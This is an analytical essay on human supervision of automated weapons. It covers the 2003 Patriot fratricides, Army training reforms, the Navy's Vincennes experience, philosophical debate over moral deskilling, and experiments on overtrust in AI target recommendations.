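The chance that Patriot would shoot at a passing friendly aircraft would be far lower than 18%, and calculating it would require a count of all the friendly flights within range of a battery. Like the inquiries, the 18% figure leaves out the errors that crews caught. However, both of the aircraft that American Patriot units shot down were friendly. The nine successes show that Patriot could engage real ballistic missiles, but they are weak evidence of whether its crews could tell when a supposed missile was something else.

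### Which failings belonged to the crews?

Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley writes that developers did not fully address this in software upgrades, and that the information was not included in crew training or procedures. Users continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles, so they had no reason to look for that error. Part of what looks like excessive trust was therefore ignorance that the Army could have corrected.

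Commanders made this worse by encouraging what Hawley's report describes as a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at both the battery and the battalion. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what their training and their commanders had encouraged.

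The Patriot crew therefore bears little of the blame for the Tornado. They failed to overrule a wrong label, but they had only a few seconds and a false idea of how reliable the label was. The people at the consoles bear more of the responsibility for the F/A-18, because the director misunderstood what the order would do. But commanders had chosen the standby arrangement, and interference had created the false track.

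### Hawley's diagnosis

Vane first asked Hawley's laboratory how to establish vigilance at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory called its study the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley identified four problems: low vigilance, unwarranted trust in the machine, training by drill, and a shortage of the expertise needed for unusual situations.

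Low vigilance is the least convincing part of the explanation, because in both incidents someone noticed a track and treated it as real. A more alert crew might have understood the air picture better beforehand, which would have helped. But if they also believed that the software could not confuse an aircraft with a missile, they could easily have fired anyway.

Unwarranted trust explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. By the time the F/A-18 was shot down, commanders no longer fully trusted the system and had added a check of their own. The check failed because the director did not keep in mind how it interacted with the automatic mode. Warning people not to trust the machine would not have fixed that, because they needed to know how it worked.

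The criticism of training has more support. The Army's own board said training emphasised "rote drills" over high-level judgement and that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. In a report released in November 2004, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for training on confusing scenarios that "contain unbriefed surprises".

Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, explain the problem as a difference between routine and adaptive expertise. Routine expertise lets crews handle standard situations reliably, while adaptive expertise lets them cope with situations their drills did not cover. Crews could join operations after passing the Table VIII certification, which experts told Hawley's team was really a "learners permit". Passing showed that a crew could cope when things were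 as they appeared to be.

Hawley and Mares draw on the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that experts under time pressure recognise a pattern, recall what worked before and quickly imagine how it would turn out this time, rather than listing and weighing options. This works only if they have seen the relevant patterns. A crew whose drills have only ever shown real missiles will mistake a false missile track for one. Adding false tracks like those of 2003 to the drills would help with only part of the problem, because the next surprise may be different. Trainees also begin to recognise a scenario after about three uses, and then learn to beat it without learning much else.

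Automation probably deskilled the crews to some extent, but the evidence is indirect, because nobody tested the same crews before and after years of automated operation. It is more likely, though, that many crew members never acquired the skills, because the Army shortened their training and reassigned them too soon. Automation made these decisions seem reasonable, since Patriot's developers had assumed that it would reduce the need for training. *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014) lists skill decay as one of three main concerns in Patriot research, along with insufficient expertise and poor crew coordination. But the paper reviews existing research, including Hawley's, so it adds little independent evidence.

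Cobb and colleagues also point out that most of this research was about fratricide. A crew can make the opposite error and let a hostile missile through after mistaking it for something friendly. Training that only taught crews to doubt the machine could make that error more common, so a fall in fratricides would not by itself prove that crews had become more skilled.

### What the Army changed, and whether it lasted

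The Army added more oversight to the chain of decisions leading to a launch. It also changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system is sometimes wrong.

A new setting called Weapon Safe also replaced the standby arrangement. Under it, an operator has to consent explicitly before Patriot engages a track, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Had it been used in the second incident, Patriot would not have fired when the launchers were made ready unless someone had also approved the shot. The setting does not help an operator judge whether the track is real.

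In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to correct many of the faults exposed in Iraq. It also tried out a larger battalion command centre, similar in concept to the combat information centre on a Navy Aegis cruiser, because officials had concluded that two people in a van could no longer manage engagements alone. Hawley reports that crews completed the training events without reaching the required performance, and that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The losses were simulated, and the crews' poor preparation made it hard to judge the new software, but the results show that the redesign had not made up for the missing expertise.

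Hawley's team then worked with the Air Defense School to demonstrate a different kind of training that used new equipment, experienced instructors and repeated practice with feedback. The results were positive, and units could afterwards buy the equipment, but there was little follow-up on the new teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. Armed Forces Journal also quotes the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who said after a later Patriot test that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

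Army personnel rules often moved Patriot operators to other posts before they became proficient. Hawley and Mares cite the psychologist Donald Norman's estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. The estimate is only a rough guide here because it does not come from a study of Patriot crews. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) lists training time and career patterns, the quality of training, and trainees' motivation as the three main obstacles to adaptive expertise.

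By 2017 Hawley thought that the Army had only partly fixed these problems. Training had not become much longer, and most changes were additions to old courses. Crews still did not stay in their roles long enough. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when operators faced unexpected situations they had not practised. This was the judgement of one well-placed observer who had been pressing for reform for years, and he gives no counts to show whether the errors had become rarer.

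Hawley had also become less confident that training could solve the problem. The rules for air-defence weapons require "positive human control", which Hawley and colleagues take to mean that a person decides whether to fire by conscious reasoning instead of going along with the system. In 2017 he wrote that this requirement had never been clearly defined, and that in practice people often claimed to meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the console. He was no longer sure what adequate training for this kind of supervision meant, and thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still called for more expertise, which is consistent with these doubts if training improves crews without making them reliable.

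### Can crews learn the new job?

Judging whether crews have reskilled requires knowing which skills they need to supervise Patriot. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) tried to identify these skills in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*. They drew up a list from earlier research and expert advice, then checked it by observing training and interviewing 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators. They settled on six: managing the crew, making decisions, interpreting information, situational awareness, operating the system, and vigilance.

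They also asked the soldiers to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 being the most harmful.

| Problem | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
| Failing to take in and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the situation | 5.1 |
| Fixing attention on one thing | 4.8 |
| Losing track of what the system is doing | 4.3 |
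| Trouble identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Accepting the system's recommendations uncritically | 3.0 |
| Managing settings and firing decisions at the same time | 2.8 |

The top answer fits the F/A-18 incident well. The low score for uncritical acceptance is more surprising, since that was central to Hawley's diagnosis. Soldiers may have seen it as a result of not understanding the system, or they may have learned to be more sceptical by 2019. People who trust a machine too much may also not notice that they do. Warrant officers, the Army's technical specialists on Patriot, worried about uncritical acceptance more than others. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that knowing the system better may make people more aware of the danger, but their groups were too small to test this.

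The study helps define what crews need to learn but did not measure whether they had learned it. The 15 operators averaged 2.9 years of experience with Patriot, compared with 13 years for the eight trainers, so the Army had the expertise, but it was scarce among operators.

Graves and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Army's courses. Warrant officers start as experienced sergeants and take a 35-week basic course. New lieutenants take the shortest of the basic courses, and only a fraction of it covers Patriot. Several warrant officers said they had served as tactical control officers, but the researchers saw only lieutenants in that role. So the person who decided whether to fire could have less formal training on Patriot than others in the unit. In one case, a private regularly served as the tactical control assistant.

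The same researchers saw training that came closer to what Hawley wanted. Before some overseas missions, a specialist team put crews through simulated air battles lasting 20 to 45 minutes, three or four times a day. The team could change a scenario and add new problems while it was running, and crews reviewed their performance after each battle. This was a serious attempt to teach adaptive expertise, but the researchers' report has no data on whether crews made fewer errors afterwards.

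Graves and colleagues then built a cheaper tool, the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer. It runs on an ordinary computer and uses a fictional mission with unclassified information. A soldier sees a series of radar pictures, decides what to do and selects the facts that most influenced the decision. The software compares the answers with the consensus of senior Patriot experts. Over the five modules, the tasks get harder and the software gives less help.

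Twenty soldiers spent a little over two hours on the modules in a single session. Thirteen were tactical control assistants and four were warrant officers. None were lieutenants, the officers who usually make the firing decision. Average scores fell from 76% in the first module to between 42% and 53% in the three hardest. Because the modules differed in difficulty, these scores do not show whether anyone improved.

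The evidence of improvement comes from the soldiers' own ratings of their understanding and skills, from 0 to 7, before and after the training. Ratings rose significantly in 6 of 11 areas. The largest rise was in setting priorities for work and tasks, from 3.9 to 4.9. The rating for recognising and countering misclassified tracks, the skill most relevant to the events of 2003, rose from 3.7 to 4.3, but the researchers did not count this rise as significant.

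Even the six positive results are weak. With 11 comparisons, some are likely to look significant by chance, and none of the six would pass the Bonferroni correction, a strict standard method of allowing for this. The study had no control group, and people who have just spent two hours training may feel more capable without being so. The scoring also rewarded agreement with experts, although the problems had no single right answer. Some soldiers disputed the experts' reasoning, and others said their own unit's procedures differed. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether the training improved decisions in real operations.

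The background questionnaire may be more informative. Fourteen of the 20 soldiers said their earlier training had often or always required them to analyse information to counter misclassified tracks. This suggests that misclassification had been added to training since 2003, at least in this brigade. But 15 also said their unit's training often or always focused on remembering and understanding procedures. More than half had been in their current assignment for six months or less.

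Together, the studies show that the Army knew more about the skills it needed and had begun to teach them, but not that crews became better at catching the machine's errors.

### Vincennes and the Navy's response

The US Navy had its own disaster 15 years before the Army's. Its Aegis system combines radar, computers and missiles to defend warships and, like Patriot, can engage targets automatically. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought it was a fighter descending to attack. Navy investigators later found from the ship's recorded data that the airliner had been climbing.

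The failure on Vincennes differed from those in 2003, when Patriot's software gave its crews wrong information and they acted on it. Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude, but people on Vincennes misread or misreported it while their ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. They would have done better to pay more attention to the machine's data, so Vincennes is poor evidence that automation makes people too trusting. It does show how badly a crew can misjudge a situation under pressure.

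The Navy spent more than ten years studying how to prevent a repeat. Hawley and Mares summarise three of its conclusions. Good decisions depend mainly on situational awareness, which requires deep technical and tactical knowledge that better displays cannot replace. Training has to teach crews to adapt when a situation does not fit their drills. Ships have to train whole teams as well as individuals. Hawley's team made similar recommendations to the Army after 2003.

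Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) and a 2024 report on automation bias from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) both compare the two systems and credit the Navy with managing automation better than the Army. Both emphasize how each service trains its people and controls the automatic functions. Scharre also wrote the preface to *Patriot Wars*.

Some evidence supports this view. Hawley says that Patriot units are not high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with very few failures because their members stay alert to small signs of trouble. His examples of organisations that do qualify include nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, which suggests that parts of the Navy know how to build such a culture. But his examples do not include Aegis crews, and a good safety record on a carrier deck is not evidence about them.

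Staffing and mission could also account for much of the difference. A cruiser's combat information centre has room for many people to look at the same problem, while a Patriot crew had two people making engagement decisions in a van. The Army's trial of a larger command centre in 2006 suggests that it saw this arrangement as a weakness in itself. Patriot batteries in 2003 also had to watch for ballistic missiles while many friendly aircraft flew nearby. An Aegis crew that rarely faces this combination has fewer chances to shoot down a friendly aircraft, however well it is trained.

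Aegis ships came under sustained attack during the campaign against the Houthis in the Red Sea. In December 2024, one of them, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 by mistake. Both aviators survived. A single incident cannot establish an error rate, but it is some evidence that the Navy's training after Vincennes had not solved the problem.

A fair comparison would measure mistaken engagements per friendly aircraft that came within range, among crews with similar warning times and threats. The Navy's training plausibly helped, but without those figures, the record does not show that it explains the difference between the two services.

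## Can overseers stay morally engaged when the machine selects the target?

The expertise that Hawley wanted for Patriot crews would not by itself keep them morally engaged. He concentrated on vigilance, trust and training, and wrote little about whether the crews of 2003 treated the decision to fire as their own. Philosophers have done most of the research on whether automation weakens moral engagement, and much of their debate goes back to Shannon Vallor.

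### Vallor's argument

Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, starts from virtue ethics, the tradition associated with Aristotle that asks what good character is and how people acquire it. She distinguishes virtue from moral skill, which is a kind of know-how. Someone skilled at honesty, for example, has learned whom to tell the truth, when, and how much. Without such skill, even someone who means well will often do the wrong thing. Virtue requires both having the skill and using it reliably and for the right reasons.

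Her argument has four premises:

1. People acquire moral skill through repeated practice, and books cannot replace it.
2. To practise the ethical use of force, soldiers need occasions to decide whom to attack, when, and with how much force.
3. Weapons that select their own targets take those occasions away.
4. Approving or vetoing the machine's choices does not give them back.

She concludes that armed forces which automate these decisions risk losing the moral skill of their members, including the people who supervise the machines.

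Vallor argues that supervision does not restore the lost practice. She expects supervisors to have too little time to investigate who is on the ground, in some systems only a fraction of a second. Each of them may also have to watch dozens or hundreds of machines. More fundamentally, she argues that judging someone else's decision takes experience of making decisions "of the very same or a similar kind". She imagines software that detects cyber attacks and asks a human supervisor for permission to strike back. If software has made these decisions for years, nobody has learned to judge whether a counterattack is proportionate, so nobody is qualified to approve one. Bainbridge had the same worry about the technical skill of later generations of plant operators.

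Vallor's argument does not depend on machines making bad decisions. She grants, for the sake of argument, that robots will one day use force more ethically than soldiers do. She would still regret the loss of soldiers' moral skill, partly because she thinks it is valuable in itself, and partly because ideals of military virtue help society distinguish soldiers from mercenaries and criminals. Someone who cares only about how many civilians die can reject these reasons, but the point about supervisors would still hold unless the machine were so good that it needed no supervisor.

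Vallor argues that soldiers' quick decisions draw on moral expertise, which lets people see the right course without working it out. She is answering the objection that soldiers rarely have time for moral reflection anyway. Her view resembles Klein's account of how experts decide under pressure, and it likewise implies that people need earlier experience of relevant cases.

Vallor's argument applies to some weapons more than others. Patriot's automatic mode removed few moral choices when it took over engaging ballistic missiles, because a missile has nobody aboard and destroying it usually protects people. The hard choices in air defence concern aircraft. Software that selects individual people to attack takes over far more moral choices.

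She does not think the loss is inevitable. In her view, whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it, and she notes that computers had so far seemed to upskill office workers as much as they deskilled them. She prefers to automate only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and to leave soldiers plenty of real decisions elsewhere. She also suggests using AI to improve soldiers' judgement, for instance by pointing out morally important features of a battlefield or giving soldiers feedback on how well their habits match their own standards of restraint. Training the programmers instead would not solve the problem, since they would have no practice in using force either.

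Vallor also doubts that simulators can help, because they may lack the detail and moral gravity of real situations. She offers no evidence for this, and it matters because if simulated decisions can teach moral skill, armed forces can automate real ones and still give people practice. Air-defence crews already get most of their practice in simulators, since real attacks are rare. They may not feel the full weight of killing a simulated airliner's passengers, but they could still learn to ask who might be aboard.

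### Does moral skill have to come from war?

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against the premise that soldiers need to practise on real decisions in war. He quotes a 2015 paper in which Vallor took a harder line on simulators and held that people acquire military virtues only in "the actual practical context of war". He argues that this view separates military virtue from the courage or honesty of civilians. Civilians would then have no basis for judging how an army behaves, which would undermine their control over it. Hardly any soldiers could become virtuous either, because most see too little combat to form the habits.

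Hovd thinks that a soldier's courage is ordinary courage applied to war. On this view, an overseer of decent character would need to learn what is happening on the screen, but not relearn right and wrong. His main example, which Vallor also uses, is the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson. In March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in and around the Vietnamese village of My Lai. Thompson realised what was happening and landed between the soldiers and fleeing civilians. Hovd traces Thompson's courage to a family that denounced racism, to his church and to the Boy Scouts as much as to the army.

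Another story that Hovd retells supports his argument better. In 2004, Paul Scharre was in a US sniper team near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six walked by with some goats, acting as a lookout for Taliban fighters. She was arguably a lawful target under the laws of war, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her. Someone with no combat experience would know that shooting her was wrong, though it took a soldier's experience to recognize that she was a lookout.

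Hovd's reply refutes the strong claim that only war teaches soldiers to be good. A weaker version of Vallor's premise survives, because in her 2013 paper she requires only practice in similar decisions. A kind person without that practice may not know which details matter, such as those that distinguish a wedding crowd from a gathering of fighters seen from above. Thompson's upbringing can't fully explain his courage, since many of the soldiers who did the killing presumably also came from ordinary, decent homes. His example is some evidence about where moral courage comes from. But he could see the massacre from his helicopter, so it is little evidence about whether someone watching a display that showed only symbols would act with the same courage.

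Hovd himself thinks moral deskilling is more likely to come from changes in the institution than from changes in individual character. He compares it to a change in the rules of basketball, which may make a player worse at the game even though his body and talent stay the same. In his view, cheap drones changed the US government's situation in a similar way. Its lawyers argued that nothing about the technology itself made drone strikes unlawful, and that the country had long used air strikes against enemy leaders. But drones allowed many more strikes, and people in the affected areas had to live with armed aircraft loitering overhead. An operator who judged every strike correctly would still have missed that harm. Hovd therefore expects the most serious loss of moral skill among military leaders, who are responsible for the campaign as a whole.

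This adds to Vallor's argument more than it refutes it, since an army could lose moral skill both at the console and at headquarters. The Patriot record gives Hovd some support, because commanders had taught crews to trust the system without question. His drone example is weaker evidence of deskilling. It suggests that leaders failed to meet a new demand, but not that they had lost an ability, or that a machine had taken over the work that would have taught it to them.

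### Is "deskilling" the right idea?

The term "de-skilling" comes from the sociologist Harry Braverman, who used it in 1974 to describe how managers and machines took control of production away from skilled workers. He was concerned with the balance of power between workers and employers. In *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, Guha and Galliott (2023) doubt that the idea fits soldiers' moral lives. They also object that the debate confuses the warrior with the soldier and rests on a highly speculative understanding of autonomous weapons. They still consider the question of moral de-skilling critically important.

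Their objection is to the framework in which Vallor puts her premises. One can drop Braverman's term and still ask whether people who stop making a kind of decision become worse at it. The charge of speculation is harder to dismiss. Weapons that choose their own targets have become less speculative since 2023, as the drone at Zaporizhzhia suggests, but their effect on their users' moral abilities remains largely unstudied.

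In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu defends Vallor against this charge and against the theologian Nigel Biggar, who expects soldiers to become "differently skilled" instead of less skilled. Güneysu answers that being differently skilled can include being less skilled. That is true, but it doesn't show whether soldiers have become less skilled. He also argues that researchers have documented deskilling in other occupations, such as nursing, so we should expect it in armies too. Those studies make a loss of professional skill plausible, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people stop caring or stop seeing what is at stake.

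Güneysu combines Vallor's argument with the work of psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken people's restraint in massacres. Under authorisation, people feel that an authority has already justified the act, so they need not judge it themselves. Güneysu thinks a machine with a long record of success could become such an authority. Under routinisation, killing becomes a series of small technical steps with no obvious moment for moral doubt. Under dehumanisation, the victims lose their identity, and he argues that software does this when it turns them into numbers. These processes could make a morally skilled person stop using that skill, a possibility Vallor's premises leave out.

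Güneysu's two case studies are less convincing than the theory. He first discusses American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Afghanistan, in which drone crews attacked unidentified people because their behaviour matched a pattern. Crews hit weddings and other peaceful gatherings even though several people often watched the same video. He infers that weapons without a human pilot would do worse. But these crews had the opportunities for decision-making that Vallor wants to preserve, so their mistakes suggest that such opportunities are not enough.

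The second case is the war in Gaza, where Güneysu sees early signs of moral deskilling among Israeli soldiers. He cites soldiers who mocked the dead and one who dedicated the filmed demolition of a building to his two-year-old daughter for her birthday. These soldiers were not supervising autonomous weapons. Güneysu also blames the army's culture, its rules of engagement and the imbalance of power between the sides, and he says more research is needed to establish how much AI contributed. He mentions reports that officers approved targets from Lavender almost automatically, but orders and time pressure could explain that just as well as a loss of moral skill.

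### The evidence from drone crews

Drone crews fight from a distance through a screen, so many writers have used them to test whether technology weakens moral engagement. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2013 that a pilot thousands of kilometres away does not need courage and sees too little of the target's humanity to feel real compassion. Rebera and Wood (2025) disagree in *Virtues and Rules in War*. They point out that a pilot who faces no physical danger may still need the courage to refuse to do something wrong, and that people often feel compassion for strangers they will never meet.

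Their best example comes from Ukraine, where drone pilots hunted a Russian conscript, Ruslan Anitin, along his trench in 2023. He came out, raised his hands and pleaded with them to spare him. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated. After officers of their brigade conferred, a drone guided him to Ukrainian lines, where he was taken prisoner. One of the pilots later said he had felt sorry for Anitin, even though he was an enemy who had killed Ukrainians.

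The case shows that a pilot can still be merciful when connected to the enemy only by a camera and a radio link. It is a single case, though, and newspapers are more likely to report a soldier whom a drone pilot spared than one killed while trying to surrender. Rebera and Wood also acknowledge that Ukrainian pilots often work near the front and are in great danger, so they are not a clear example of fighting without risk.

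The more serious problem with applying this example to overseers is that pilots were flying the drones. They found Anitin, watched him and had to choose whether to strike, so they still had all the occasions for moral judgement that Vallor thinks automation will remove. A person monitoring a weapon that selects its own targets might have seen Anitin only as a detection with a confidence score, or not at all. If the drones had been in the "Terminator" mode that Kokhanovskyy described, with no video and no way to intervene, nobody could have accepted his surrender. Rebera and Wood treat piloted drones and autonomous weapons together because both reduce the risk to the soldiers who use them, but their example is evidence only about fighting at a distance, not about delegating the choice of target to a machine.

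The same limit applies to research on the mental health of drone crews. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle et al., 2014) surveyed 1,084 operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). That is lower than the 10–18% it cites for military personnel returning from deployment, but higher than the rate of less than 1% in drone operators' medical records. Otto and Webber (2013) used medical records to compare 709 US Air Force drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and earlier diagnoses, they found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups.

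So at least some people who kill through a screen suffer for it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it feels like a video game to them. But neither study measured moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. PTSD can follow from frightening or gruesome experiences that involve no guilt, and shift work and long hours also wear drone crews down. The 95.7% who did not meet the criteria were not necessarily morally disengaged either, because a pilot can take a decision seriously, believe it was right and feel no lasting distress.

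*A Taste of Armageddon*, an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, weighs moral injury against moral deskilling. Autonomous weapons could spare soldiers moral injury by relieving them of killing, but this might also stop them from developing military virtue. That makes distress hard to use as a measure of moral engagement. If overseers of autonomous weapons were less distressed than drone pilots, they might have stopped feeling responsible for the killing, or they might have been exposed to less of it. To tell which, researchers would have to ask them about particular decisions and about what they would refuse to do.

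### The moral buffer and the sense of agency

Mary Cummings, who also led the Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report on supervisory control, warned in *Creating Moral Buffers in Weapon Control Interface Design* (2004) that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" by putting psychological distance between people and the consequences of their actions. When a computer recommends a target, the person who approves it may feel that the computer is partly or even wholly responsible.

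A moral buffer could appear the first time someone uses a system, and a different display might remove it. Moral deskilling takes years and would be hard to reverse. Short experiments can therefore test for a buffer, but they cannot show whether anyone loses moral skill over a career.

Psychologists have studied this question through the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. They can ask people how much control or responsibility they felt, or use an indirect measure called intentional binding. In a typical experiment, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People usually judge the delay to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something moved their finger, so researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of agency.

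*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian et al., 2012) applied this measure to people supervising a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings. As the autopilot did more, the delays seemed longer to participants and they reported feeling less in control. They did in fact have less control, and nobody's life depended on the result. The experiment shows that automation can weaken people's feeling that they caused an action, which is one part of treating a decision as their own.

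*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Caspar and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to the military case. Cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to others nearby. One kind of trial posed a moral problem and two did not. Each cadet did one block of trials without AI support, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI.

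The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult trials. They also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, including the conservative one, so it seems that having an adviser reduced their sense of responsibility whichever way it leaned. Cummings's idea predicts this. On the indirect measure, however, the cadets' sense of agency rose in the morally difficult trials. Perhaps the moral weight of a choice made them feel more strongly that the action was theirs, even while the AI made them feel less answerable for it.

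The two experiments varied different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In Berberian and colleagues' experiment, the indirect measure fell as the machine did more. In the cadets' task, it rose with the moral difficulty of the trial. The psychologist Marc Buehner has also argued that intentional binding reflects a belief that one event caused another, not a feeling of having acted. If he is right, the cadets' own reports are the better guide, though people may also say they feel less responsible because that seems the natural thing to say when an AI was involved.

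These measures also don't capture whether people feel they originated a decision. Kong (2026) separates that feeling from the sense of controlling an action or its outcome, and argues that generative AI can influence people while they are still forming a decision. An officer could feel fully in control of pressing the button and never notice that the software had already determined whom to attack. Neither experiment tested someone who only watches a weapon that acts unless stopped. That person may do nothing, which leaves no key press from which to measure intentional binding.

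### Can delegation free people for moral judgement?

A more hopeful reply to Vallor is that machines could take over some decisions and leave people more attention for those that matter most. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) develops this idea for AI systems that users cannot inspect. Wood and Rebera do not dispute that practice matters, but they deny that automation has to leave people without chances to practise.

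Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource that decisions use up and rest restores. In their view, a commander should not use an opaque system by default. She may delegate to one only if she would otherwise run out of the judgement she needs for current and coming decisions, and transparent software and human colleagues can't help. If an enemy opens a second front, for example, she might let an autonomous system shoot down incoming missiles and drones while she decides about everything else. Wood and Rebera hope that commanders who lose some technical skills this way could develop humane ones, because deciding when to delegate and within what limits would exercise their judgement.

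They also propose a test. If a commander's remaining capacity for judgement were scored from 100 down to 0, a commander who had delegated anything should end the day near 0, because otherwise she delegated more than she needed to. This makes sense as a guard against lazy delegation, but it would be risky in practice. A commander near 0 would have little judgement left for a surprise attack that evening, and armies normally keep reserves for this reason. She would also have to estimate her own remaining judgement, which exhausted people are often bad at.

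It is also uncertain whether making decisions uses up a person's capacity for judgement. Fatigue and overload do make decisions worse. But Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested a related theory, that self-control runs down with use, on more than 2,000 participants in 23 laboratories and found almost no effect. Self-control and moral judgement are different, so this doesn't refute the proposal, but it is a reason not to base a rule for commanders on it.

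Wood and Rebera concede that under their rule, if one system always saves the most effort, commanders will always delegate the same task first, and the skill for that task may disappear. They see no sure way to prevent this. Patriot is an example, because ballistic missiles arrive so fast that crews hand over the same decision every time.

The freed attention also has to be put to good use. The US Army responded to Patriot's automation by shortening crews' training, and an organisation could also use the time it saves to attack more targets. Delegation can leave room for moral judgement only if someone makes sure the freed time and attention aren't used up by other things. Wood and Rebera's commander, who decides for herself when to use the machine, has far more freedom to do this than a lieutenant at a console whose mode of operation others have chosen.

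### Why blame does not keep people engaged

If armed forces made one named person answerable for every engagement, that person would not necessarily feel responsible at the time. Wood and Rebera hold that delegating a task to a machine can redistribute responsibility but never eliminate it. That is a sensible principle about who should answer for a death. But the cadets who worked with an AI themselves decided to attack, and they still felt less responsible for the decision.

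In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots mishandled the aircraft.

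After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. The reprimand fits her description fairly well, because he had made a mistake but was not responsible for the false track or the standby arrangement.

The same job can have both a moral buffer and a moral crumple zone. The operator feels that the machine made the decision, but the organisation blames the operator after a disaster. Blame is a poor way to keep operators engaged because it comes after the event, and so rarely on a reliable system that most operators will never know anyone who was blamed. The threat of punishment also cannot give operators information missing from their display, or more than a few seconds to think.

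An operator who wants above all to avoid blame will usually agree with the machine, even when he doubts it, unless his service also protects those who refuse in good faith and turn out to be mistaken. Suppose he doubts a track that the software has labelled as a missile. If he accepts the label and it is wrong, he can point to the software, his training and his orders. If he overrides it and the missile is real, people on his own side may die because of a choice that was plainly his. If he overrides it correctly, a friendly aircraft flies on and perhaps nobody ever learns that it was nearly shot down.

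## How well do people check targets that a machine proposes?

A decision-support system does nothing until a person approves its proposal, so its overseer avoids the Patriot operator's worst problem, a weapon that fires if he hesitates. But approval is a safeguard only if the person can tell a bad proposal from a good one and has time to do so. Experiments with civilians and cadets give some idea of how people treat a machine's advice about targets. The wars in Gaza and Iran show what approval can involve in practice, though the public record of both is incomplete.

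### Advice from a robot that guesses

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to pick targets for a simulated armed drone. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage a drone strike does, and explained that letting enemies go would also lead to civilian deaths. In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

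The robot could not analyse the images, although it introduced itself as a fallible partner that could. It disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. The first experiment tested 135 students in a laboratory, and the second tested 423 American adults online.

| Result | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
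| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identifications that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, people almost never changed their answer.

Accuracy in the rounds where the robot disagreed was 41%, which is worse than a coin toss. The robot disagreed at random with students who were usually right, so it was usually wrong when it disagreed. A student who always switched to the robot's answer would have been right in only about 28% of those rounds. Participants in both experiments switched more often when their first answer had been wrong, so their own judgement still had some influence. The robot disagreed in only half of the rounds, so the loss of accuracy over the whole task was about half as large as these figures suggest.

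It is debatable whether the participants checked badly, because they had almost nothing to check. The photograph no longer carried its symbol, and their average confidence in their first answer was only about 55%. In the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale), and nobody told them after a round who had been right. People who believe their partner is more capable have good reason to defer when unsure. The participants' mistake was to believe the robot was more capable when they had seen no evidence that it was.

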